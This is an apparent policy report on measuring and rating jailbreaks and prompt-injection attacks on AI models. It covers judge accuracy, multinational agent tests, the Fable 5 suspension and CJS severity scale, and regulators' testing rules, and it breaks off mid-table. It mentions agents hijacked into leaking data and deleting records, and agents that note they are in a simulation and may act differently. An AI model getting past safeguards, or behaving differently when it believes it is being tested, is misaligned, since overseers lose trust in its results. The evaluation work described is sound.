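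Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They give two conditions that together justify comparing two rates. The probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own probability accurately (measurement validity). Comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients took part. In the invented case, comparing a rate from the broad rule with one from the narrow rule would fail it too. The language-model judge fails the second condition because it applies the right rule badly.

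To make success rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling, what the attacker knows and can do, and how they combine repeated attempts. In one experiment with 100 harmful prompts, the average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat as the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) rose, except at the highest settings. But the chance of success varied much more from prompt to prompt. Since retries help mainly with prompts that work occasionally, two laboratories using different temperatures might report similar success rates for single attempts but different rates when they allow ten.

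Automated judges can miss most harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. It reports precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful, and recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general-purpose language models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

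The share of responses a judge flags as harmful equals the true share multiplied by the judge's recall and divided by its precision. If 40% of the responses in such a set were harmful, the classifier would flag about 47%, the language model with the highest recall about 30%, and the one with the lowest about 3%.

The paper recommends publishing a judge's precision and recall, along with a success rate corrected for precision. That correction removes false alarms but does not add back the successful attacks the judge missed, so the lowest figure would fall from about 3% to 2.4%, further from the true rate. A full correction would also divide by recall.

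Even the full correction may not carry over to another model. In this example, the classifier must be wrongly flagging about 13% of the harmless responses. If a more resistant model gave harmful answers only 1% of the time, the same error rate would produce a reported rate of about 14%, nearly all of it false alarms. The real error would probably be smaller, because a resistant model's plain refusals are easy to grade. Laboratories still need to check the classifier on responses from the model they are testing, especially when that model rarely gives harmful answers.

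*ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a defense against jailbreaks, finds that language-model judges agree only moderately about the same responses, even when they are of the same style. It therefore reports its results under several judges. Any two institutes could take the same precaution, since regrading saved responses takes far fewer resources than repeating the attacks.

### One test in ten languages

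Nine of the Network's ten members, again all but the United States, took part in the multilingual exercise, run in the months before February 2025. Singapore led the exercise and used Moonshot to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and the mixed category of jailbreaking and prompt injection. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third language model judged the responses, people at the institutes checked them in their own languages, and the human verdict prevailed when the two differed.

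On average, people rated 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not disclose which model is which. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English, so the safeguards mostly carried over.

The gap was widest for jailbreaking. In Japan's tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The figures for the other model were 33% and 23%. In 127 cases where the two languages produced different content, Korean annotators found 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English. The French gap was smaller, at 8 to 10 points. A developer that tested only in English, or relied on a shared library with only English attacks, would have missed much of this weakness.

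The size of the gap is less certain. The Farsi and Cantonese test sets left this category out. The participants also put the operator's instructions and the attack into a single message, although the original benchmark keeps them separate. This probably made the attacks harder to recognise in every language, so the difference between languages is better evidence than the rates. The main text also says that about 50% of responses in Japanese were acceptable for at least one model, but Japan's own figures imply 36% for one model and 67% for the other, and Vij and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

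The automated judge disagreed with people in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less. The most common cause was the error in the invented example, a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Japan's detailed counts, among 400 responses to harmful requests, people marked 81 from one model and 30 from the other as unacceptable. The judge marked 41 and 11. It never rejected a response that people accepted, so it could serve as a first screen, but its scores would have understated one model's failure rate by about half and the other's by almost two-thirds.

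Human reviewers were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes one changed their mind on a second reading. French and English annotators reached different verdicts on responses with similar content because they differed on how much detail makes an answer useful to a criminal. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so differences between annotators could account for up to a fifth. The Japanese annotators could see the automated verdict before giving their own, which may have made the two agree more often.

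Some items no longer tested the same thing after translation. One prompt was a request for help using *The Waste Land* without permission, but T. S. Eliot's copyright has expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotator works. In other cases, a model passed because it had misunderstood the request. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score largely measures its English responses to Telugu prompts.

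Vij and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. Their results came from a single run per language, although they had repeated the tests in English and Japanese and thought the runs consistent enough. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. Both models date from 2024, so the exercise is more useful now as a study of testing than as a guide to current products.

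### Testing agents together

The same nine members took part in the agent exercise. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Each agent had 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were harmful requests from the user, some included an instruction that an outsider had planted in material the agent would read, and others were ordinary requests that could go wrong if the agent was careless. The agents ran on one large closed model and one smaller open-weight model. Two other models acted as judges.

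The closed model passed 46% of its tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The open-weight model passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for the open-weight model.

These pass rates don't convert into attack success rates. An agent that resisted a planted instruction still failed if it refused the user's legitimate request. In the tasks that called for care, an agent also failed if it couldn't use its tools properly. About 30% of ordinary tasks in English went wrong in execution, so a low score may mean an agent was dangerous or only incompetent. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of task, which would make low scores easier to interpret.

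The automated judges disagreed with people more often than in the earlier exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the average disagreement at about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other, with a range of 15% to 41% across languages. Judging an agent is harder because the judge has to follow a long series of actions. Part of the increase may also come from better procedure, because this time the organisers kept the automated verdicts off the main annotation sheet. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people, so adding a fixed correction to every score wouldn't work.

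Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. With 156 tasks, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks, and each model had only one run per language. Translation mistakes made some tools fail. A few agents also wrote that they were in a simulation, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently with real money or data.

UK AISI led the cybersecurity half, which measured how well agents could attack simulated systems and didn't test safeguards. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts at each task. An agent succeeded by finding a hidden string of text. This is probably the easiest kind of test to share, because testers don't have to debate what counts as success.

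On Intercode, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the tasks, and the other model did so in 57%. A single run, as used in the fraud tests, would have missed this variation. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five is a useful starting point for other laboratories deciding how many attempts to run.

An agreed test can also contain an error, and institutes that all ran it would then get matching but wrong results. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Searches of the records found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Some of those tasks were still solvable, but the faults probably lowered the scores.

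The published results are inconsistent about which model was sensitive to temperature. In the detailed analysis, model E got worse as the temperature rose, and its average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. Model F hardly changed. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap. The detailed figures are almost certainly right, so anyone who relied on the summary would adjust the settings of the wrong model.

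### Two countries, one model

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 measured its hacking ability. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks about exploiting known software flaws. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field, scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average.

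The two institutes call these results preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the scores don't compare safeguards. The only finding about Kimi K3's own safeguards is that they didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks. Because the institutes published one set of results, outsiders can't tell whether each would have reached the same numbers alone.

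Korea and Singapore published separate results. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how both institutes ran the same 11 scenarios on the same three models, ten times each, for 660 runs in all. The agents did office work, such as handling refunds or enrolling new employees, without anyone attacking them, and the institutes checked whether they leaked private data. Each task had 5 to 15 specific conditions for correctness and safety, and both institutes used the same language model as judge.

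| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Safety conditions met, Singapore | Safety conditions met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% | 84% | 79% |
| B | 36% | 14% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 14% | 3% | 64% | 60% |

The judge is unlikely to explain the gap, because people who checked a tenth of the runs disagreed with it about safety 18% of the time in both countries. Singapore AISI attributes the differences in results to how each institute set up the exercise and built the software around the agents. The two institutes had accepted some differences in servers, prompts and the simulated users the agents talked to.

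The measure also magnifies small differences, because a run counts as fully safe only if it meets every safety condition that applies. With four independent conditions, an agent that meets each one 84% of the time will be fully safe in about 50% of runs, and one that meets each 79% of the time in about 39%. The gap grows from five points to eleven, which would account for about half of the difference between the two countries' results for Model A.

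The close agreement on Model C, 64% in Singapore and 60% in Korea, is misleading. The institutes left out conditions that never applied, such as a limit on what an email may contain when the agent sent no email. These made up 26% of Model C's conditions in Singapore and 82% in Korea, where the agent usually failed before it could leak anything. Korea's figure therefore rests on only 47 conditions, compared with 293 for Singapore's.

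Closer agreement on set-up would probably narrow these gaps, and the Network's best-practice guidance is partly meant to achieve that. For now, the order of the models is more dependable than their scores. Korea and Singapore ranked all three alike, and in the multilingual exercise the Japanese annotators and the automated judge agreed about which model was worse. But those models' scores were far apart, and a different judge could easily reverse the order of two that were closer. Fixed thresholds are riskier still, because a rule that at least half of an agent's runs must be fully safe would pass Model A in Singapore and fail it in Korea.

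## Rating how serious a reported attack is

Two organisations can agree on how often an attack works and still disagree about how serious it is. An attack success rate counts every success equally, whether the model explained a textbook exercise or helped someone break into a bank. Whoever receives a shared attack therefore needs a severity rating too, especially when the attack works on a model that millions of people are using. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had no common way to rate one jailbreak, and Anthropic's newest models went offline for more than two weeks.

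### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a "safety margin". A jailbreak could therefore get past them and obtain only help with a harmless request that they would normally block.

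Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report, and on 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

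That day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the finding a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. It argued that recalling models for such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The statement didn't mention the exploit code, which Anthropic first described on 30 June.

By then Anthropic had run its own comparison, in which many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have unlocked harder tasks the researchers never tried. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique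 to Mythos. In an account quoted by Willison (2026), the security executive Katie Moussouris, who read the report for Anthropic without pay, described IT experts asking Fable to help find and patch bugs.

The government said much less about the danger. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg account carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", but that describes the source rather than the attack. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and imposed the controls only as "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge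 of export controls, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Outsiders therefore can't tell what the two sides disagreed about. Officials may have thought the jailbreak was far more dangerous than Anthropic did, or they may have agreed about the danger and wanted a faster fix. A shared severity scale would help with the first disagreement but not much with the second.

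The government relented in stages, and on 26 June Lutnick let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Resilient Cyber's newsletter essay *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

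Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after his department evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they reach people who should not have them. Fable 5 returned the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and no standard for other developers, so developers still don't know how serious a jailbreak would have to be for the government to act again.

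### The draft scale

Within days of the models' return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer gives the jailbreak points on four criteria:

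- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score requires expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that mixes good and useless answers scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to sort them.
- **Breadth** is the number of targets, tasks or attack types on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
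- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The scorer adds the points to get a provisional level, unless capability gain is zero. In that case scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. The scorer may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it are that one output is dangerous enough by itself, that no fix is likely soon, or that the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings. Combinations deserve their own rule because flaws can look harmless alone, as the two in ChatGPT Agent did until CAISI combined them with a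 hijacking attack.

Adding the scores lets high marks on three criteria make up for a low mark on the first. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that gives attackers almost nothing new could therefore outrank a confidential one that helps experts a great deal. The scorer can raise the confidential jailbreak's rating but can't lower the public one's. Multiplying the scores would keep the rating low when attackers gain little, but a single zero, such as the one for confidentiality, would make the whole rating zero.

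### An invented case

Suppose an online children's game has toy padlocks to solve, and its AI helper must not open them for the players. A tester finds a wording that makes the helper open them anyway. Here, each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, and the cut-offs are made up: a total of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 16 critical.

| | 1 March: the tester tells only the company | 8 March: someone posts the wording online | 1 June: a free app opens the same padlocks |
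|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 (opens padlocks that defeat most players) | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 3 (works on most types of padlock) | 3 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 (usually works by the second try) | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Level | CJS-2 (medium) | CJS-3 (high) | CJS-0 |

The helper behaves the same way on all three dates. The rating rises in March because more people know the wording and can use it, which is reasonable. But a leak from a shared attack library would also raise the severity of many of its entries at once, and a confidentiality agreement in a bounty program would keep a rating down for as long as everyone honoured it. The zero for discoverability is always partly a guess, because an attacker may have found the same technique independently.

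### Why the same behavior gets different ratings

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software, to show how a rating changes over time. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the attacker would gain nothing, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, and the rating would be CJS-0.

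The right baseline is harder to choose for newer abilities, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question for the industry. The CJS baseline includes other companies' models, so a jailbreak's rating can fall because a competitor released something. If a developer released an open-weight model that could find very difficult flaws and had no safeguards, every jailbreak that unlocked only that ability in other models would drop to CJS-0. That rating would be right for a company deciding what to repair first, since repairing its own model would no longer keep that ability from attackers. But it would be badly misleading as a measure of danger to the public, which the release would have increased.

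A moving baseline also makes older entries in an attack library hard to compare with newer ones. Two entries might both be rated CJS-0, one because the answers were always useless and the other because public tools caught up a year later. To distinguish them, a library would need to record the date of each rating, the tools the scorer used for comparison, and all four scores. It would have to collect the other three scores even when capability gain is zero, although the draft lets the scorer stop at that point.

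Ratings can also go back up. A technique that gained an attacker nothing on Fable 5 might be serious on a later model with abilities that no other tool has. Testers should therefore keep their CJS-0 entries and rerun the attacks on new models, which takes little work once an attack is in the library.

### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. The CVSS base score combines a subscore for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with one for the damage. *CRESS* (2026), which applies a similar method to computer hardware, notes that scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium in CVSS version 3.1.

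The CVSS base score doesn't depend on what other tools can do. Log4Shell has kept the maximum score of 10.0 it received in 2021, while the rating for a jailbreak that gets a model to find it has fallen to CJS-0. Both ratings are correct, because CVSS describes what the flaw can do to an unpatched computer and CJS describes what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. *CyberDualEval* (2026) similarly grades requests for exploit demonstrations on four levels, according to how much work would remain before an attacker could use the answer. That amount can differ greatly between requests about equally severe flaws.

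CVSS also shows how people can misuse a severity score. For years, US federal agencies and many companies used it to set repair deadlines, although a base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or the affected computer is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision framework called SSVC. A third system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

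The CJS scale avoids part of this problem by counting discoverability, but it has no criterion for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act autonomously on a company's production systems. The same jailbreak could get the same CJS level on both, but it could shut the company down only in the second case. Users of the model would have to adjust the rating for where it runs, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never made such adjustments with CVSS.

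A method from software testing might have clarified the June dispute. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) limits a CVSS score to what the tester demonstrated and records the possible worst case separately. In the paper's example, a tester finds a database error but extracts no data, so the finding can't score above medium. The second score reflects the possibility that an attacker could extract everything. Anthropic and the Commerce Department might have agreed on a low first score for Amazon's finding and argued about the second, which further testing could have helped to settle.

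### Who should assign the rating

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have a capability gain of zero, so its rating would stop at CJS-0. Anthropic had argued against the controls on the same grounds before it published a scale that assesses capability gain first. The argument is sound for setting priorities, but given that order of events, critics can fairly ask who should own the scale.

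Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand red teaming, which gives developers a reason to understate the severity of a successful jailbreak. They still support the CJS scale, but they want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. They also want a company that overrides the expert to get its leaders' approval and include the case in published statistics. This would help with a weakness in the draft, which bans lowering the total but doesn't stop a company from giving low scores on the four criteria.

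Resilient Cyber would rather see the work merge with an effort outside the companies, preferably OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8. The newsletter's author, a founding member of AIVSS, admits the bias. The founding group also includes people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so a move to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence without removing it. The developers' participation has some value, because Amazon is helping to write the scale and its researchers reported the jailbreak, which suggests that the drafters are at least willing to expose one another's weaknesses.

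CNAS, a Washington think tank, would give the rating to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, try them on models from across the industry, and judge the result on four axes:

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Nearest CJS criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt, one field or several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | A single reply, a conversation or long work by an agent | None |
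| Unlocks | How dangerous the material is, and whether people can already get it | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

Having the government rate attacks would stop companies from grading themselves, but the government had just taken two models offline without publishing its reasons. It would be better for both to rate each attack, provided they published the scores behind their ratings. If the company gave a jailbreak 0 for capability gain and the government gave it 3, they would at least know to test capability gain next.

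### Attacks outside the scale

The CJS scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It leaves out the biological jailbreaks that UK AISI and OpenAI spent much of 2025 on, and the indirect prompt injections that fill the competition libraries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. The four criteria would make sense in biology, but capability gain would be much harder to score. Anthropic could give the same software flaws to several models and compare the results within days, but nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce a working weapon.

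Some other scales already measure part of an attack's seriousness. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 10 for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and copyright, among other harms. The score depends on how much prohibited content the model produces. A model that repeated a public textbook could therefore get a high score, although its capability gain under CJS would be zero.

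*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading a hijacked agent by the worst action it took. At level 0, the agent does only what its user asked or refuses the planted instruction. At level 6, it carries out a chain of increasingly serious actions, such as sending private content to an outside address and then deleting the record. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark, one defense had an attack success rate of zero but still let an agent leak information across a boundary. A panel of language models mostly reproduced the grades, but the models shared a weakness in recognizing escalating chains. Laboratories that all relied on the same testing methods would repeat this kind of error.

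### Use since July

In late November 2026, Anthropic still called the CJS scale an early draft on its page. No other developer or government appears to have announced using it. Anthropic has said it will use the ratings to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

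Others still need some kind of rating. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published in October, advises that before releasing any details, evaluators consider an attack's severity, how well it transfers, and how easily developers can patch it. In July, Resilient Cyber had warned against a future in which every developer and regulator has a separate scale and everyone else must translate between them. A shared library can limit that problem by recording the facts most of these scales depend on: what the attack unlocked, on how many tasks, after how many tries, who had the technique, and what other tools could do at the time. Anyone could then rate the entry again when a scale changed.

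## What regulators accept as adequate adversarial testing

A regulator can learn from a severity rating how bad one attack is, but not whether the developer looked hard enough for others. The European Union, the United States and China have each published official documents on testing AI models, but none of them requires developers to work through MITRE's ATLAS or OWASP's list, or to run their tests on Inspect. These catalogs and tools could still become a standard test in practice, because an official can check a developer's testing against a familiar list much more easily than judge how skilled the attackers were.

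### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not specify how many attacks to try, which classes of attack to cover or what attack success rate is acceptable.

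The requirements for standardised protocols and adversarial testing are in tension, because adversarial testing is most useful when it goes beyond the standardised protocol. A developer could cite a shared attack library as its standardised tool, but it would have more trouble arguing that a fixed library from 2025 still reflects the state of the art, now that UK AISI can generate universal jailbreaks automatically.

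Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but a developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show another adequate way to comply. Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test measures what it claims to), external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory) and reproducibility. Signatories must also assess how far someone could get around their safeguards, and a list of old attacks that no longer work is weak evidence for that assessment.

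The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory may do without them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception may matter a good deal while skilled attackers are scarce, as Gray Swan has found when recruiting for its competitions.

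After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on those evaluators' inputs, or on the model's answers, without permission. Evaluators who test through a developer's servers still depend on its promise not to use their attacks, but a signatory that broke that promise would now have to answer to a regulator.

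The AI Office learns about the testing mainly from a report the developer submits. Under the Code, the report should include at least five random samples of the testers' prompts and the model's answers for each relevant evaluation, with more on request. Five samples would probably miss a rare failure. If 1% of attacks succeeded, the chance that five random samples would include a success is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). Signatories should also include any runs that matter for understanding a risk, but the developer decides which those are. To judge the attacks, an official would do better to request a few hundred samples and have someone experienced read them.

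The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of these models until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office had promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith during the first year, which is now over. Developers still have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. For its own evaluations, the AI Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model or its source code. These are the strongest powers of the three systems, but the European test for adequacy is perhaps the least definite, so developers will learn what it requires mostly when the AI Office disputes a report.

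### The American order and the secret framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

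The order covers what a model can do and doesn't mention attacks on safeguards, so whether a model crosses the threshold depends on its hacking ability, regardless of how easily it can be jailbroken. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the process, and the order doesn't name NIST's testing center, now CAISSI, whose agreements with developers are the better-known American route to testing safeguards.

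The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and a White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the thresholds, the covered models and the list of trusted partners remained unknown to the public and to much of the industry.

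Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Those versions would presumably have most of their final safeguards, so the agencies could test the safeguards too.

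The framework doesn't cover open models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. This gap matters less for testing than for policy, because the government can download and attack an open model without the company's cooperation, as the British and American institutes showed with Kimi K3.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now "choosing which companies can release their products". That goes further than the order's text, which disclaims any such power. But Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June under export controls, a separate power, so a developer may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary review.

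The two sides reached an agreement in September, yet the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the index that came with it. The government withheld every record it had found:

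| Withheld records | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 |
| Draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

For the framework itself, the government relied on exemptions for national security, for information protected by another statute, and for internal deliberation and legal advice. It warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security" from disclosure. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

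There are good reasons to keep test items secret, as with the held-out set of an attack library, and here secrecy also stops hostile states from studying them. The case for keeping the rules secret is much weaker. A seven-page document can hardly contain a bank of test items, and the order treats the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework separately. The government could probably publish what it tests for, how many attempts it allows and what happens to a model above the threshold without revealing any test items.

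The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It suggests using federally funded research centers, including one at MITRE, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and defense contracts, and they have no stake in the result because their terms restrict outside work. The agencies would still make the final decision. Adding these assessors seems worth the delay, because a secret test used by a small group is likely to contain mistakes like the wrong file name in the Network's hacking exercise.

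### NIST's sequestered tests

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that keeps test data secret and publishes the results. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), an organisation submits an original dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models for testing. NIST runs the models in an isolated environment on data they can't have seen. For each eligible model, it then publishes the model's name, dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty.

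An institute could in principle submit part of an attack library to such a program. Every developer would face the same attacks, none could train on them, and the public would see the scores. NIST also plans to handle sensitive but unclassified data eventually. A university group with a promising set of attacks would have an option besides publishing it or keeping it private.

NIST's AITE program is a long way from adequate adversarial testing. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the program's first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. It started with results from only one model and will accept very few more in the current phase. Keeping the test data hidden also wouldn't make the test adaptive.

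Another NIST project moves away from a common test. Its draft TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) describes four stages for an organisation to build its own assessment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. Customised tests would help prevent a testing monoculture, but if two companies each designed their own, their results would again be impossible to compare.

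### China's question banks

China comes closest to prescribing an attack library. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public and lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern political and social order, nine concern discrimination, and the rest include trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

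An appendix tells providers what to build for the assessment:

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each political or social risk, 100 for each type of discrimination | Weekly |
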